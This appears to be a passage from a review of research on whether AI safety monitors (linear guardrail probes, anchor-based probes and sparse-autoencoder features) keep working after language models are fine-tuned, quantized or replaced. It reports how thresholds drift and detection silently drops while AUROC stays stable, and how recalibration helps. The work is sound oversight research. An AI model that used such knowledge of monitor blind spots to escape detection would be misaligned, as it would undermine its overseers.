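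An operator with many monitors might want to know which to recheck first. Duan predicted the change in each monitor's AUROC from information available before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. For updates left out of the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, against 0.63 for the best table of past averages. When a whole family of updates was left out, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.58. The advantage was smaller for an unseen monitor (0.67 against 0.62) and smallest for an unseen model (0.67 against 0.64), where there was only one other model to train on. The predictions are accurate enough to help decide which monitors to recheck first, but not to replace the tests.

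### A stable ranking with a drifting threshold

Duan measured ranking, but a deployed monitor also has a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 such updates, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so Duan's criteria would have flagged none of them.

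In the worst case, replacing the base Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the probe's false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% and the share of harmful prompts it caught from 39.6% to 79.1%. In the one case that went the other way, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

Nine of the ten increases came from updates to base models, but the type of update may not be the cause, because the prompt format also differed. In eight of those nine tests, Shire and Kim gave both models plain text without the chat format that instruction-tuned models expect, and in the ninth the format changed along with the model. When they tested updates between instruction-tuned models, they used the chat format throughout.

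Most of the drift follows the as + b pattern from the algebra. If harmless prompts had scores with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, each old score x becomes roughly

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold set to flag 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the threshold flags 9.2% of harmless prompts, and if the spread also grows by 20%, it flags 13.4%. In 63 tests across layers, calculating from the changes in both mean and spread gave the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. Using the change in the mean alone did so in 73%.

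To correct the false positive rate after an update, the operator can run 1,000 saved harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold at the top 1% of their scores. In all nine tests, this returned the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The detection rate didn't always recover, however. In the Mistral-7B example, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

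Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim found that it preserved AUROC. But when they fitted the map by regression, the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 models and datasets they tried. When they restricted the map to rotations and reflections, it missed in 13 of the 27. One possible reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, which matters most for a threshold in the tail.

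Re-estimating the probes' scaling on live traffic raised the false positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target. This is the prevalence effect from the algebra, since the probes had learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while 1% of the traffic was harmful. Re-estimating on the balanced training prompts instead brought the rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target.

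Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves with LoRA, and the median loss in AUROC was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They don't explain the difference, but part of it may come from the choice of layer. They report results for the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan's figures cover six layers, whether or not an operator would choose them. In Shire and Kim's tests of released models, AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers.

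Even a little fine-tuning could move the threshold. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Training for 100 or 400 steps did less damage than training for 25.

### Coordinates relative to anchor examples

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, change what it reads. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each input by the angle between its activations u and those of each anchor v:

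s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

If the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input at (3, 4) makes angles of 53.1° and 36.9° with them. The probe takes these angles as input, one per anchor, however many activations the model has. In the "global" version, u and v each consist of the activations of several layers joined into one long list.

Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on the data behind Duan's refusal monitor, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, with LoRA and QLoRA. The table shows the range of losses across the four fine-tunes of each model, in hundredths of AUROC:

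| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The global version was clearly the most robust, but the anchors may not be the main reason. In the larger model, anchors made single-layer probes less robust. The tests didn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together, so combining layers could account for much of the gain.

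Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' original activations instead of recomputing them with the updated model, so the result can't be explained by the fact that rotating all activations preserves the angles between them. When they did recompute the anchors' activations, the global probes didn't reliably improve. After one LoRA fine-tune of the 3B model, the loss grew from 0.036 to 0.065.

The refusal monitor was the most stable of Duan's four monitors, but here ordinary probes on the same data, in one of the same models, lost 5 to 8 hundredths. So how well a monitor survives seems to depend on the particular fine-tune as well as on what the monitor detects.

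Anchors also let a probe be moved to a different model, which ordinary probes can't do if the two models have different numbers of activations. On questions from a standard knowledge test, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 when moved to one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. But probes that predict whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct scored only 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained directly on that model.

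### Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

LoRA changes a model less freely than the full training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training usually starts with supervised examples, then uses human or automated preferences, and often ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Shire and Kim followed two model families through these stages. The supervised stage of OLMo-2 multiplied the false positive rate by 5.9, although the prompt format changed at the same time. Each of the four later steps they tested, in OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, multiplied it by between 0.78 and 1.06.

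They also describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment closed much of that gap but sometimes made a probe worse. Duan's 111 successes out of 111 may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning can also make a frozen probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a word-pairing task much like the one in *Legible Failures*. As a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model learned to write code by reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A retrained probe reached 0.792, recovering only about half the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's cases. Some of the information had apparently become harder for a linear probe to read.

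The position a probe reads from may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their post-trained versions. It found that probes transferred between versions with little loss when they read activations within the text, but worked only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, which may be another reason Shire and Kim's rankings were more stable.

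Most of the evidence on larger models concerns whether the information survives an update. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes for truth on OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters made fewer errors after post-training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that AUROC for detecting errors stayed nearly the same at every layer across five reinforcement learning checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Both appear to fit new probes to each version, so neither shows that a frozen probe would keep working.

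### Labelled features and concept axes

Researchers also reuse sparse autoencoder features after a model changes. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compares each feature's activations when the original and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B process the same text. A feature "survives" if its activations in the two versions have a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

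| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original, but almost a fifth of its features no longer met the standard. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this. Most of the losses were moderate. At 6 bits, every feature that failed still had a correlation of at least 0.5, but at 4 bits more than half fell below that. Features with higher peak activations were more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter.

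These results look much worse than those for probes, which barely degraded under quantization, including at 4 bits. The rounding here was the simplest kind, with one scale per output channel, while the probe study used methods that are generally more careful. The measures also differ, because a probe's AUROC can stay high even if individual scores become noisier.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that autoencoders trained on a base model remain relevant after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning repurposes the features. If so, a feature could stay active while the label researchers gave it becomes misleading.

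In all these experiments, researchers fitted probes or features to a finished model rather than building concepts in during training. The same mechanism applies to a concept whitening layer if a developer fine-tunes the layers below it and keeps μ, W and Q frozen. The developer could instead continue the alternating training that Chen and colleagues used, which uses concept images to realign the axes. If the developer of a bottleneck model fine-tunes the whole network on final labels alone, the training no longer penalises wrong concept scores, so the "bone spur" score could come to reflect whatever helps predict arthritis.
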